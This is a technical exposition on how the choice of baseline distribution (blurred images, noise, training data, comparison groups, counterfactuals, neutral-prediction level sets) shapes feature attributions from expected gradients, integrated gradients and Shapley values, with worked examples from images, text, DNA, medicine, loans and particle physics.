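A pilot run can also miss rare baselines. Suppose one row in 500 gives a feature an attribution of 100 and all the others give it 0. The exact average is 0.2, and getting a standard error of 0.05 would take about 8,000 draws. But a pilot of 100 draws has an 82% chance of missing that row, in which case the estimated attribution and its estimated standard error are both 0. Running the model once on every row of the background set takes little compute and can find baselines with unusual outputs, which the user can then sample separately and weight by their share of the data. It won't find baselines like $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$, which have the same output but very different attributions.

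## What feature absence means when baselines are drawn from data, noise or blur

The baseline distribution determines what it means for a feature to be absent, so choosing one means deciding which values represent an unknown pixel or blood pressure. Drawing more samples brings an estimate closer to the exact expected gradients for that distribution, but it can't show whether the distribution is a sensible one.

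*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* treats each baseline as an assumption about absence. For images, it compares blurred copies, uniform noise, Gaussian noise and training data. A linear model already separates them, because expected gradients then gives each feature its coefficient times the distance between its value and its mean over the baselines. Take a pixel with a coefficient of 1 in the middle of an evenly coloured area, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and suppose that this pixel averages 0.2 in the training data:

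| Baselines | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Training data | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Uniform noise | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise around the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred copy of the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Blurred copies

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This fits most people's idea of missing visual information, since the picture remains but loses detail. However, Sturmfels and colleagues point out that a pixel similar to its neighbours hardly changes, so it gets little attribution.

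For example, suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbors, and repeating the end pixels, gives a blurred baseline of 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. If the model adds up the brightness, the attributions are 0, 0, −1/3, 1/3, 0, 0. Two of the three white pixels receive zero attribution, although together they supply two thirds of the output. The attributions sum to zero because blurring didn't change the total brightness.

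A wider blur reaches further into the white area, but an extremely wide one turns the baseline into a single flat colour. As with any constant baseline, pixels of that colour then get no attribution. Drawing the blur width at random would give a distribution of baselines, but it would only mix the problems of narrow and wide blurs.

A lightly blurred photograph still shows roughly what is in it. If a network gives the blurred copy half the original's score, the attributions explain only the other half. Sturmfels and colleagues raise a similar objection to the maximum distance baseline, which sets each pixel to black or white, whichever is further from its actual value. No pixel can then match its baseline, but the baseline is a stark negative of the photograph, so it still contains a lot of information about the image it should be removing.

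### Uniform noise

To avoid the bias towards edges, the user can draw every pixel independently, with all brightness values equally likely. This assumes that nothing is known about a missing pixel, not even what its neighbours look like.

When the baseline is a single noise image, some of its pixels will happen to be close in value to the input's, and these get almost no attribution, which leaves random holes in the attribution map. Averaging over many noise images removes the holes. For a linear model, however, the average attribution is the same as with a plain mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels get zero.

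The same can be nearly true of a network that responds to patches rather than single pixels. The brightness of a pixel drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, but the average over a patch of 10 by 10 independent pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.03. A network that averages over patches in its first layers therefore responds to every noise image much as it would to a plain grey one, so drawing many noise images adds less variety than it seems to.

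### Gaussian noise around the input

The third option adds Gaussian noise to the explained input itself, so that $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where each entry of $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference $x - x'$ is then $-\varepsilon$, and the point on the path is $x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

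(The formula in the article by Sturmfels and colleagues lacks the minus sign, which makes no difference to the absolute values that they plot.)

In a linear model the derivative is a constant $w_i$, so the attribution is $-w_i\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i] = 0$ for every feature at every input, however large the coefficient. Completeness also requires the attributions to sum to zero, since noise centred on the input leaves a linear model's mean output unchanged.

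What remains for other models is curvature. For small noise, the slope at the shifted point is approximately the slope at $x$ plus $(1-\alpha)\sum_j \varepsilon_j\,\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$. After multiplying by $-\varepsilon_i$ and averaging, the slope at $x$ drops out because the noise has mean zero. The terms with $j \neq i$ drop out because the noise in different features is independent. Only one term survives:

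$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx -\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) splits attributions into a slope term and a curvature term for each feature, plus interaction terms for groups of features. To second order, averaging over centred independent noise removes the slope and interaction terms, which are usually most of what people want to know.

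These attributions are hard to interpret as feature importance. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the attribution is $-0.25$, although the output rises steeply with $x$. The product $x_1 x_2$ has no curvature in either feature alone, so both features get zero attribution at every input, including $(3, 1)$. The saturation problem also returns. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ almost never reaches the bend at 1, so the only feature gets almost no attribution.

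Sturmfels and colleagues truncate the noise to the valid pixel range, which changes this result near the ends of the range. The noise can then only darken a white pixel, so in a linear model its attribution is about $0.8\,\sigma w_i$ when $\sigma$ is small, and a black pixel gets the negative of that. As $\sigma$ grows, the truncated noise approaches uniform noise.

They also call expected gradients "quite similar" to SmoothGrad. One version of SmoothGrad averages the gradient times the noisy input, $x + \varepsilon$, and always takes the gradient at the noisy image instead of somewhere along the path. For a linear model, though, this version gives $w_i x_i$ and expected gradients gives 0, because the two methods multiply the gradient by different factors.

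Maps made with Gaussian baselines may look reasonable partly because of sampling error. For a linear model, the exact attributions are all zero, but an estimate from $n$ draws has a standard error of $|w_i|\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A map of absolute values therefore shows random speckle that is brightest where the coefficients are largest, and rescaling the map for display hides how small the values are. With the 500 draws that Sturmfels and colleagues used, such a map would resemble a noisy picture of the coefficients' magnitudes.

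### Training data

Drawing baselines from the training data means assuming that a missing feature takes its usual values. Sturmfels and colleagues justify this by pointing out that supervised learning already assumes that training and test examples come from one distribution, so missing values don't need a different one.

Unlike noise drawn independently for each feature, baselines drawn from the data also preserve the correlations between features. Each baseline is a complete example, so neighbouring pixels resemble each other and a patient's height fits their weight.

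When baselines are drawn from the training data, values that are ordinary in that data get little attribution. If the training set contains only intensive care patients, a blood pressure that would alarm a family doctor may be close to the mean and get almost no attribution, even if the model gives it a large coefficient. The attribution is correct as a comparison with other intensive care patients, but it would mislead a reader who takes it for a comparison with healthy people.

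### Realistic baselines, unrealistic blends

Training examples are realistic, but expected gradients computes most of its gradients at blends of two examples. An image halfway between two photographs is a double exposure, and Sturmfels and colleagues note that such images don't belong to the training distribution unless one makes "some strange convexity assumption". Natural photographs don't form a convex set, which is a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its members.

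Marginal Shapley values have a related problem, because they require inputs that mix features from two examples. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call these inputs splices in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, and show five of them for a handwritten digit. They object that a network isn't trained on such inputs and may behave erratically on them.

Blends and splices fail in different ways. Suppose a health model takes height, weight and body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) as three separate features:

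| Input | Height (m) | Weight (kg) | BMI entered | BMI implied by height and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline patient | 1.60 | 60 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Explained patient | 2.00 | 100 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Blend, halfway | 1.80 | 80 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Splice, height from the baseline | 1.60 | 100 | 25.0 | 39.1 |

The blend is slightly inconsistent, while the splice is absurd. In general, a blend preserves every linear relation that holds throughout the data, such as percentages that sum to 100 or two columns that are copies of each other. Splices usually break these relations, though they can be better for features that are always 0 or 1.

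Even when every point on the path is realistic, the attributions can depend on how the model behaves off the path. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ give the same output for every real example and every blend of real examples. Expected gradients still gives all the credit to $x_1$ for the first model and to $x_2$ for the second, because each slope measures the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed, which never happens in these data.

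### Filling in missing features independently or conditionally

Is it a fault to separate two models that never disagree on real data? This question divides the people who work on Shapley values. Continue with $f = x_1$, let $x_2$ be an exact copy, let both have mean 0, and explain the output of 1 at the input $(1, 1)$. The two games differ in one entry:

| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
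|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the marginal version draws $x_1$ from all the data, where its mean is 0, while the conditional version draws it from the cases with $x_2 = 1$, where it is always 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives marginal Shapley values of $(1, 0)$ and conditional ones of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Expected gradients also gives $(1, 0)$ because the model is linear.

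Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using a binary form of this example. They consider it plainly wrong to credit a feature that the model ignores. Their deeper argument separates a property of the world from the number entered into the program. The two copies may be correlated in the world for many reasons, but inside the program the numbers cause the output and don't affect one another. To find out what one number does, we should therefore set it by hand and let the others keep their usual distribution. This gives the marginal expectation and requires no knowledge of causes in the world.

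When Janzing and colleagues wrote, the theory behind SHAP called for conditional expectations, and the software approximated them with marginal ones. They conclude that the marginal expectations are the right quantity, and that estimating the conditional ones more accurately would not be an improvement.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out to produce such estimates. In their view, the value of a group of features should be the best prediction of the model's output from those features alone, which uses everything the known features reveal about the unknown ones. In their simulations with three Gaussian features and a linear model, all their estimators beat the marginal version once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. But they measured error against the exact conditional values, so the result shows that marginal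 values are poor estimates of conditional ones, not whether people should want conditional or marginal values.

Frye and colleagues offer evidence that doesn't depend on the definition in this way. They generated 10,000 points, each with 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector found the outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation should have ranked those five features highest. The marginal version failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version failed far less often. The marginal version's failures came from splicing, which can mix readings of 0 with readings of 1 and so create another outlier.

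Expected gradients would have a similar problem with a differentiable detector. About half the baselines would have the other hidden value, and on the path from those baselines to the input, most features would pass through 0.5, a value that is rare in the data when the noise is small.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the people. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed much the same. They argue that if the second network had merely learned to infer sex from other features, it was as biased as the first, and the marginal values did not show this.

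Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite lesson from the same behaviour. If an auditor forbids the use of a certain feature, conditional values may still credit that feature in a model that doesn't use it, making a compliant model appear to break the rule. In a linear model of diabetes that used only three of ten features, the conditional method also credited the other seven.

Both arguments are sound because they are about different questions, and an auditor may well need to answer both. The marginal value of sex shows whether the score would change if someone altered that entry on the form, while the conditional value shows whether the entry helps to predict the score.

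### Loans and genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data depends on its use. An applicant turned down by a bank needs to know what the bank's model responded to, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist who trains a model to find out which genes matter is using it only as a tool and needs an explanation that is true to the data.

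For the bank, they trained a logistic regression on loan records and ranked each applicant's features by attribution. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in output (here, the log odds of default) from setting that feature to its average. The result was therefore guaranteed, and the experiment illustrates what "true to the model" means more than it tests the idea.

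The gene experiment is stronger evidence because the correct answer was set independently of the model. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. They also tried an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and found that marginal values could then share some of the credit among those genes too.

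Conditional values depend on which unused features the user includes in the explanation. With one copy of $x_1$, the original and the copy each get half the credit, and with two copies, each of the three gets a third. Chen and colleagues saw this in a mortality model that didn't use BMI. When they added BMI to the explanation, it received credit and the other features' share fell.

A third position takes account of causal relationships in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces conditioning on a feature with intervening on the real quantity it represents. In the example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both effects of a hidden common cause, changing $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the values are $(1, 0)$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the values are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The data and the model are identical in the two cases, so the user has to know the causal structure from another source.

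Later work hasn't settled what feature absence should mean. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still calls it an ongoing debate. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey treat it as a modelling decision that every study should report, which seems right as long as people ask different questions about the same prediction.

### Why expected gradients cannot give the conditional version

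Expected gradients always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, so no baseline distribution can produce $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for $f = x_1$.

Even for features that the model does use, the conditional game needs more than one distribution. It needs the distribution of $x_2$ given $x_1$ when $x_1$ is present, and the distribution of $x_1$ given $x_2$ when $x_2$ is present. With ten features there are 1,024 groups, nearly all with a distribution of their own. One of the estimators of Aas and colleagues weights each training row by how close it is to the explained input on only the features in the current group, so every row gets a new weight for every group. Expected gradients draws a complete baseline once and has no group of present features to condition on.

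The conditional version is still hard to estimate. One approach is to use the training rows that match the explained input on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this gives all features equal attributions when every value of the input is unique, because any one value then identifies the row. In their diabetes example, adding a tiny amount of noise gave BMI and sex identical attributions. Counting nearby values as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how "nearby" is defined.

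Keeping only the part of each gradient that points in a direction in which the data vary does not always recover the conditional Shapley values. It does for the exact copy, where it gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. But if $x_2$ is twice $x_1$, for instance because someone recorded it in different units, this method gives $(0.2, 0.8)$ at the input $(1, 2)$, while the conditional Shapley values are still one half each.

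### Drawing baselines near the input

A simpler idea is to keep expected gradients but draw the baselines from training examples that resemble the input being explained. Short paths between similar examples usually stay closer to the data, so the blended inputs along them are more realistic.

This doesn't bring the attributions any closer to the conditional values. In the example with the copied feature, suppose the examples near $(1, 1)$ average 0.9. Expected gradients then gives $(0.1, 0)$. The ignored feature still gets no credit, and the credit for $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.1 because the baselines are now neighbours with nearly the same output.

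Aas and colleagues describe the same difference between Shapley values and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around the explained input. If the prediction is the probability that a person will crash their car, Shapley values explain how it differs from the average for all drivers, and LIME explains how it differs from the average for similar drivers. Similar drivers share most of the reasons for a high risk, so LIME's explanation leaves those reasons out. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes moving from a narrow comparison to a broad one in forecasting. If all baselines equal the inputs of an earlier run, the attributions explain the change between the two runs. If the baselines come from a broader distribution, the attributions explain the difference from an average reference forecast.

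When baselines are drawn from a tight, symmetric neighbourhood of the input, the method approaches the Gaussian case and measures mostly curvature. Baselines that depend on the input also make predictions harder to compare. The attributions for each input sum to its output minus a reference output, which is the same for every input when baselines come from the training data but varies between inputs when they are neighbours, blurred copies or noise centred on the input.

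A baseline can also be deliberately chosen to be close to the input. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a study of medical data, defines a perfect baseline as one that differs from the patient only in a minimal set of causal features and gives a neutral prediction. All other features then get zero attribution by design. This is useful if the model really has such a small set of causes, but finding that set is a large part of the explanation problem.

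### Text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, only 50,000 points in the embedding space correspond to tokens. Nearly every point on a line between two embeddings matches no token. The network never received the midpoint between "good" and "bad" in training, so it may not process that vector as it would a word like "mediocre".

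Drawing baselines from training text makes the endpoints realistic but creates an alignment problem. The method compares the third token of one sentence with the third token of another, even though the two may be unrelated. Sentences also differ in length, and if the user pads a short baseline, the attributions of the input's last words partly measure the difference between having text and having none.

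A model trained to fill in blanks has a special mask token for a hidden word. As a baseline, this token comes closer to real absence than any colour does for a pixel, because the model has learned to process it. However, blends between a word and the mask are still unlike anything in the training data. Splices avoid this problem because each position holds either the original token or the mask, though they may contain more masks than any training input did.

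Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase of the sentence as another possible reference. The attributions then reflect only the effect of the wording, since the meaning is ideally the same at both ends of the path. Their example for proteins is an isoelectric sequence, which presumably means one that is electrically neutral at the same acidity as the original.

### DNA

Networks that take DNA sequences as input usually represent each position by four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The all-zero baseline therefore has no letter at any position, which is impossible in a real sequence. A common alternative is to shuffle the letters of the sequence being explained many times and use the shuffled copies as baselines. These contain the same letters but not the original's patterns, such as the short motifs that proteins bind to. Absence then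 means that the order of the letters carries no information.

Shuffled baselines suit a search for motifs if the motifs are long enough. If all letters are equally common, a particular motif of eight letters turns up by chance in about 1.5% of shuffled sequences of length 1,000. A motif of four letters turns up about four times per sequence, so the baselines usually still contain it.

A plain shuffle can also change the DNA in ways that may affect a network's output. In human DNA, for example, C is followed by G much less often than it would be if the letters were in random order, so a plain shuffle creates too many of these pairs. Researchers therefore often use a shuffle that preserves the count of each pair of adjacent letters.

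Using shuffled copies of a sequence as baselines removes the effect of letter composition from the total attribution. Suppose a model counts the letters G and C. Every shuffled copy has the same count as the original, so the attributions sum to zero. If half the letters are G or C, each G or C gets $+0.5$ and each A or T gets $-0.5$. A user who looks only at the total would conclude that nothing in the sequence affected the model's output.

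The attribution of a position is the sum of the attributions for all four letters, including the three that are absent. For example, a linear model might give A a coefficient of 2, G a coefficient of 1 and the other letters 0. At a position with the letter A, if the letters are equally common in the shuffled copies, A gets $2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$ and the absent G gets $-1 \times 0.25 = -0.25$, for a total of 1.25. Showing only the value for A would overstate the position's attribution and break completeness.

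The path between a sequence and its shuffled copy passes through inputs where a position might be 70% A and 30% G. No molecule has such a position, and the network was trained only on zeros and ones. Shapley values avoid these mixtures if each position is treated as one player and taken whole from either the sequence or the shuffled copy, but they require many more model calls.

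## Choosing the baseline distribution by the model's output or the question asked

Baselines built from data, noise or blur represent the absence of features by what the baselines look like. A user can also choose baselines to fit the comparison they want to make, such as comparing a rejected loan applicant with accepted ones. Another option is to choose inputs on which the model's prediction is neutral, meaning the output it would give with no information about the case.

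### The comparison group

Merrick and Taly point out that an attribution answers a contrastive question ("why this output rather than that one?") and that the baseline distribution fixes the contrast. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by their income minus twice their debt, both in thousands of dollars, and accepts scores of 25 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 10, so the bank rejects them. The model is linear, so expected gradients depends only on the group means:

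| Baselines drawn from | Mean income | Mean debt | Mean score | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 16 | 18 | −10 | +2 |
| Accepted applicants | 70 | 10 | 50 | −30 | −10 |
| Accepted applicants with similar incomes | 45 | 8 | 29 | −5 | −14 |

This applicant owes slightly less than the average applicant, so debt counts in their favour in the first row. When the baselines are accepted applicants, debt counts against this applicant, though income is the bigger reason. When the baselines are accepted applicants with similar incomes, debt becomes the main reason. All three rows are correct, but an applicant who asks why the bank rejected them probably wants the second or third.

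*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) also uses the example of rejected and accepted applications, and adds one about a newborn girl. If the question is why her predicted adult height differs from the benchmark for girls, the baselines should all be girls. Sex then gets no attribution because it never differs between the input and a baseline, so restricting the baselines to a group can leave a feature out of the explanation.

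The user must also define the group. "Accepted" could mean accepted by the bank's staff in the past, or given a score of at least 25 by the current model. Retraining the model can change the second group but not the first.

### Background events in particle physics

In particle physics the comparison group is often obvious. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024), Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues trained a network to separate simulated collisions that produce two hypothetical heavy quarks (the signal) from ten kinds of collision that known physics explains (the background). They used background events as baselines because physicists want to know what distinguishes signal events from the background.

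An all-zero baseline makes little sense for such data. Some of the features can't be zero, an angle of zero is a particular direction, and a collision whose features are all zero is not a physical event.

"The background" can mean two things here, because the ten processes occur at very different rates. Bardhan and colleagues drew about 20 events from each process and averaged the attributions in two ways. One average weighted every process equally. The other weighted each process by its cross-section, which measures how often it occurs, and so imitated the mixture that a real detector records. The second average is less precise because two of the processes are by far the most common. If they carry most of the weight, the average depends mainly on about 40 of the 200 baselines.

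In the feature ranking averaged over 5,000 signal events, the summed momentum at right angles to the beam came first with every baseline. The masses of the reconstructed jets (sprays of particles) reached the top five with the zero baseline and with equal weights, although they hardly distinguish signal from background. They ranked much lower with weighting by cross-section.

Bardhan and colleagues then retrained the network on only the top-ranked features. With up to about 15 features, the rankings from background events gave higher accuracy than the ranking from the zero baseline, and the two weightings differed little. This is good evidence that the features ranked highest using background events are useful for the task, but weaker evidence about which features the original network used, since a retrained network can rely on different ones.

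### A healthy version of the same patient

When the baselines are images of other, healthy people, the attributions also reflect differences in anatomy unrelated to health. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* avoids this by using a counterfactual baseline, a generated healthy version of the patient's own image. The model must detect almost no evidence of disease in this baseline, which must also be a plausible medical image and close to the original.

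The study used two kinds of generative model to make healthy versions of a patient's image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier predicts that the patient is healthy, and turns the code back into an image. A diffusion model adds noise to the image, then removes it while steering towards healthy images, without using the classifier. Either model can produce 50 slightly different healthy versions, which gives expected gradients a separate baseline distribution for every patient.

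The test data came with outlines of the diseased regions, so the study could measure what share of the total attribution fell outside them. Lower is better:

| Baselines | Pressure recordings of the gullet | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 50 random training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 images of healthy patients | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One healthy version of the same image (VAE) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
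| 50 healthy versions of the same image (VAE) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Drawing baselines only from healthy patients hardly changed the result. Matching the baseline to the patient helped much more. A single counterfactual baseline did about as well as 50, probably because the 50 were so similar to one another.

Some of the overlap with the outlines comes from the method itself. Unchanged pixels get zero attribution, so a generator that edited only the diseased region would guarantee a perfect score. But the generators weren't that precise. When the plain difference between the image and its healthy version was used as the explanation, 87% to 97% of the total fell outside the outlines, so the classifier's gradients added information. The diffusion model did about as well as the VAE, which suggests that the improvement didn't depend on using the classifier to make the baselines.

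More seriously, counterfactuals can hide a model's mistakes. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise the label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, because that hospital sees sicker patients. A good generator would leave the label unchanged, so the label would get zero attribution. Baselines drawn from other patients' X-rays, many without the label, would reveal the problem.

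### Canonical integrated gradients, step by step

If the user has no particular comparison in mind, Hentschel proposes a default question: why does the model give this prediction and not the neutral one? His method, canonical integrated gradients (CIG), appears in a working paper dated July 2026. It works as follows:

1. Choose the neutral prediction $f_0$. For a model that predicts a quantity, this is the mean outcome. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class.
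2. Consider all inputs for which $f(x) = f_0$. These form a level set, like a contour line on a map.
3. Give each training example $x_j$ a weight that depends on its prediction gap $r_j = f(x_j) - f_0$. The weight is proportional to $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (r_j/\tau)^2\big)$, so examples close to the level set count most. The bandwidth $\tau$ determines how quickly the weights fall off, and Hentschel sets it to a low percentile of the absolute gaps, such as the fifth.
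4. Adjust the weights so that the weighted mean prediction is exactly $f_0$.
5. Compute integrated gradients from each training example and take the weighted average.

Step 3 is necessary because hardly any training examples lie exactly on the level set. For step 4, let $q_j$ be the weights from step 3, scaled to sum to 1, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the weighted mean and variance of the gaps. The adjusted weights are

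$$w_j = q_j\left(1 - \frac{\mu\,(r_j - \mu)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

If $\mu$ is positive, this moves weight from examples with high predictions to those with low ones. Among all weights that give a neutral mean, these are the closest to the original weights by a chi-square measure. If any weight is negative, setting it to zero would shift the mean away from neutral, so Hentschel solves the problem again, requiring every weight to be nonnegative.

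Here is the calculation for four training examples, a neutral prediction of 10 and $\tau = 2$:

| Prediction | Gap | Weight after step 3 | Weight after step 4 | Weight in expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.25 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.572 | 0.650 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.393 | 0.324 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| Weighted mean prediction | | 10.31 | 10 | 10 |

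Equal weights also give a mean prediction of 10, so by completeness the attributions from expected gradients and from CIG have the same sum, $f(x) - 10$. Expected gradients reaches this mean by weighting the examples with predictions of 4, 9, 12 and 15 equally, while CIG puts almost all of its weight on the two with predictions close to 10.

In the running example, CIG gives the same result as expected gradients. The outputs at the two baselines, 0 and 4, are equally far from the mean of 2, so the baselines get equal weights.

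### A regression with an exact answer

Hentschel first tests CIG on the function $f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean output is 2, so $f_0 = 2$. The output at the mean input $(0,0)$ is 1, so that input isn't neutral.

The function is a sum of one-feature functions, so integrated gradients from a baseline $x'$ is simply

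$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - 1)^2 - (x'_1 - 1)^2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = x_2 - x'_2 .$$

Over the whole distribution, $(x'_1 - 1)^2$ has a variance of 6 and $x'_2$ has a variance of 1, so the between-baseline variance of expected gradients is 7 when summed over the two features. On the level set, $x'_2$ must equal $2 - (x'_1 - 1)^2$, which rules out most of the extreme values. The summed variance for CIG is 1.83, so expected gradients requires 3.83 times as many baselines for the same precision.

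The attributions also differ. Neutral inputs have an average $x_2$ of about 0.44 and an average $(x_1 - 1)^2$ of about 1.56, compared with 0 and 2 in the whole distribution. At the input $(0, 0)$, expected gradients gives $(-1, 0)$ and CIG gives about $(-0.56, -0.44)$, both of which sum to $-1$.

The model adds $x_2$ to everything else, and this input has an average $x_2$, so an attribution of 0 seems natural. CIG gives $-0.44$ because inputs with an output of 2 usually have a higher $x_2$. Most values of $x_1$ contribute less than 2, so $x_2$ must be higher for the output to reach 2. CIG's attribution for $x_2$ would therefore change if the model treated $x_1$ differently, even though the two features don't interact. The attribution from expected gradients would stay the same.

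Hentschel takes the CIG attributions as the target, so he calls the difference between the two sets of attributions the "bias" of expected gradients. He points out that this bias doesn't shrink as the number of baselines grows. If expected gradients were the target, CIG would have the same bias with the opposite sign. Hentschel also says that the methods answer different questions. The lower variance of CIG doesn't show that it answers the better question, since a single fixed baseline has no between-baseline variance and isn't necessarily a good choice.

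### Digits and house prices

The second test uses 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and a network that classifies 98.1% of the test images correctly. Hentschel explains the logit of the predicted class, where logits are the scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. He first subtracts the average of all the logits, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

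On 540 test images, the variance advantage nearly disappeared, with a median ratio of 1.08 compared with 3.83 in the regression. Each pixel's importance, averaged over all images, was almost the same under both methods (correlation 0.989), but they agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55% of images. Part of that disagreement may be sampling error, because the shortened version of CIG used 23 training images, whose unequal weights made them equivalent to about 14 equally weighted ones.

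The small variance advantage probably reflects a shortage of neutral images. A neutral image would have to look about equally like all ten digits, which is rare in data that a model classifies accurately. The weights also suggest a shortage. Before Hentschel shortened the list of images, the weights were equivalent to equal weights on 341 of the 1,257 images, or 27%, compared with 8% to 9% in the regression and the house-price test. If he chose the bandwidth by the same rule, the weight can be spread over so many images only if most of them are about equally far from neutral. The average is then neutral mainly because clear images of different digits balance one another, as they do in expected gradients.

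For house prices, the neutral prediction is the mean logarithm of the sale price, which corresponds to about $165,000. Hentschel trained a network on half of the 2,930 sales in a dataset from Ames, Iowa, and explained its predictions for the other half. The overall importance of the features was nearly identical under CIG and expected gradients, with a correlation of 0.996. But for individual houses, the top feature under CIG differed from that under other baselines in 17% to 20% of cases. A homeowner who asks about one prediction could therefore get a different main reason depending on the baseline.

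CIG took 1.5 seconds to explain predictions for 1,000 houses, while expected gradients took 18.7 seconds. CIG was faster because it used 123 baselines instead of 1,000. With all 1,465 training examples as baselines, it took 17.6 seconds. Both methods computed a full path from each baseline. The usual algorithm for expected gradients is much faster because it uses only one random point per draw.

### Equal probabilities as the neutral prediction

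CIG defines a classifier's neutral prediction by how common the classes are. Others use equal probabilities, and the choice can reverse the explanation. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a model gives one patient a risk of 20%. The attributions sum to $+19$ percentage points if the neutral prediction is the disease's frequency, so they are an explanation of why the risk is high, but they sum to $-30$ points if it is 50%, which makes them an explanation of why the risk is low. Someone who knew only how common the disease is would predict 1%, so the frequency seems the better starting point here. Equal probabilities suit a user who wants to know why the model chose one class over another.

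Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that the baseline should be uninformative to the model, whereas black images and noise are uninformative only to people. Tan measures this by the entropy of the model's output, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$. Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal. Gradient ascent can be used to search for an input with maximum entropy, which then serves as the baseline for every explanation of that model.

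Tan tested this with baselines that had the same value for every feature. On small artificial tables where the relevant features were known, the attributions were most accurate near the value with the highest entropy. Handwritten digits had no known correct attributions, so Tan compared against a consensus of several attribution methods. For two networks, the best baseline almost coincided with the point of highest entropy. For two others, where that point was far from zero, the best baseline moved towards it without matching it closely. These results are less informative about a search in which every pixel can vary separately, because very different images can then have the same maximum entropy.

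FRInGe, a method by Martino and Tschiatschek, starts at the explained image and changes it in small steps until the class probabilities are as equal as it can make them, so no input has to be chosen in advance. The probabilities follow a Fisher–Rao geodesic. To find this curve, the method treats the square roots of the probabilities as a point on a sphere of radius 1 and follows the shortest arc to the point where all the probabilities are equal. For example, with two classes and a starting probability of 0.9, the probability halfway along the arc is 0.72, compared with 0.70 on a straight line.

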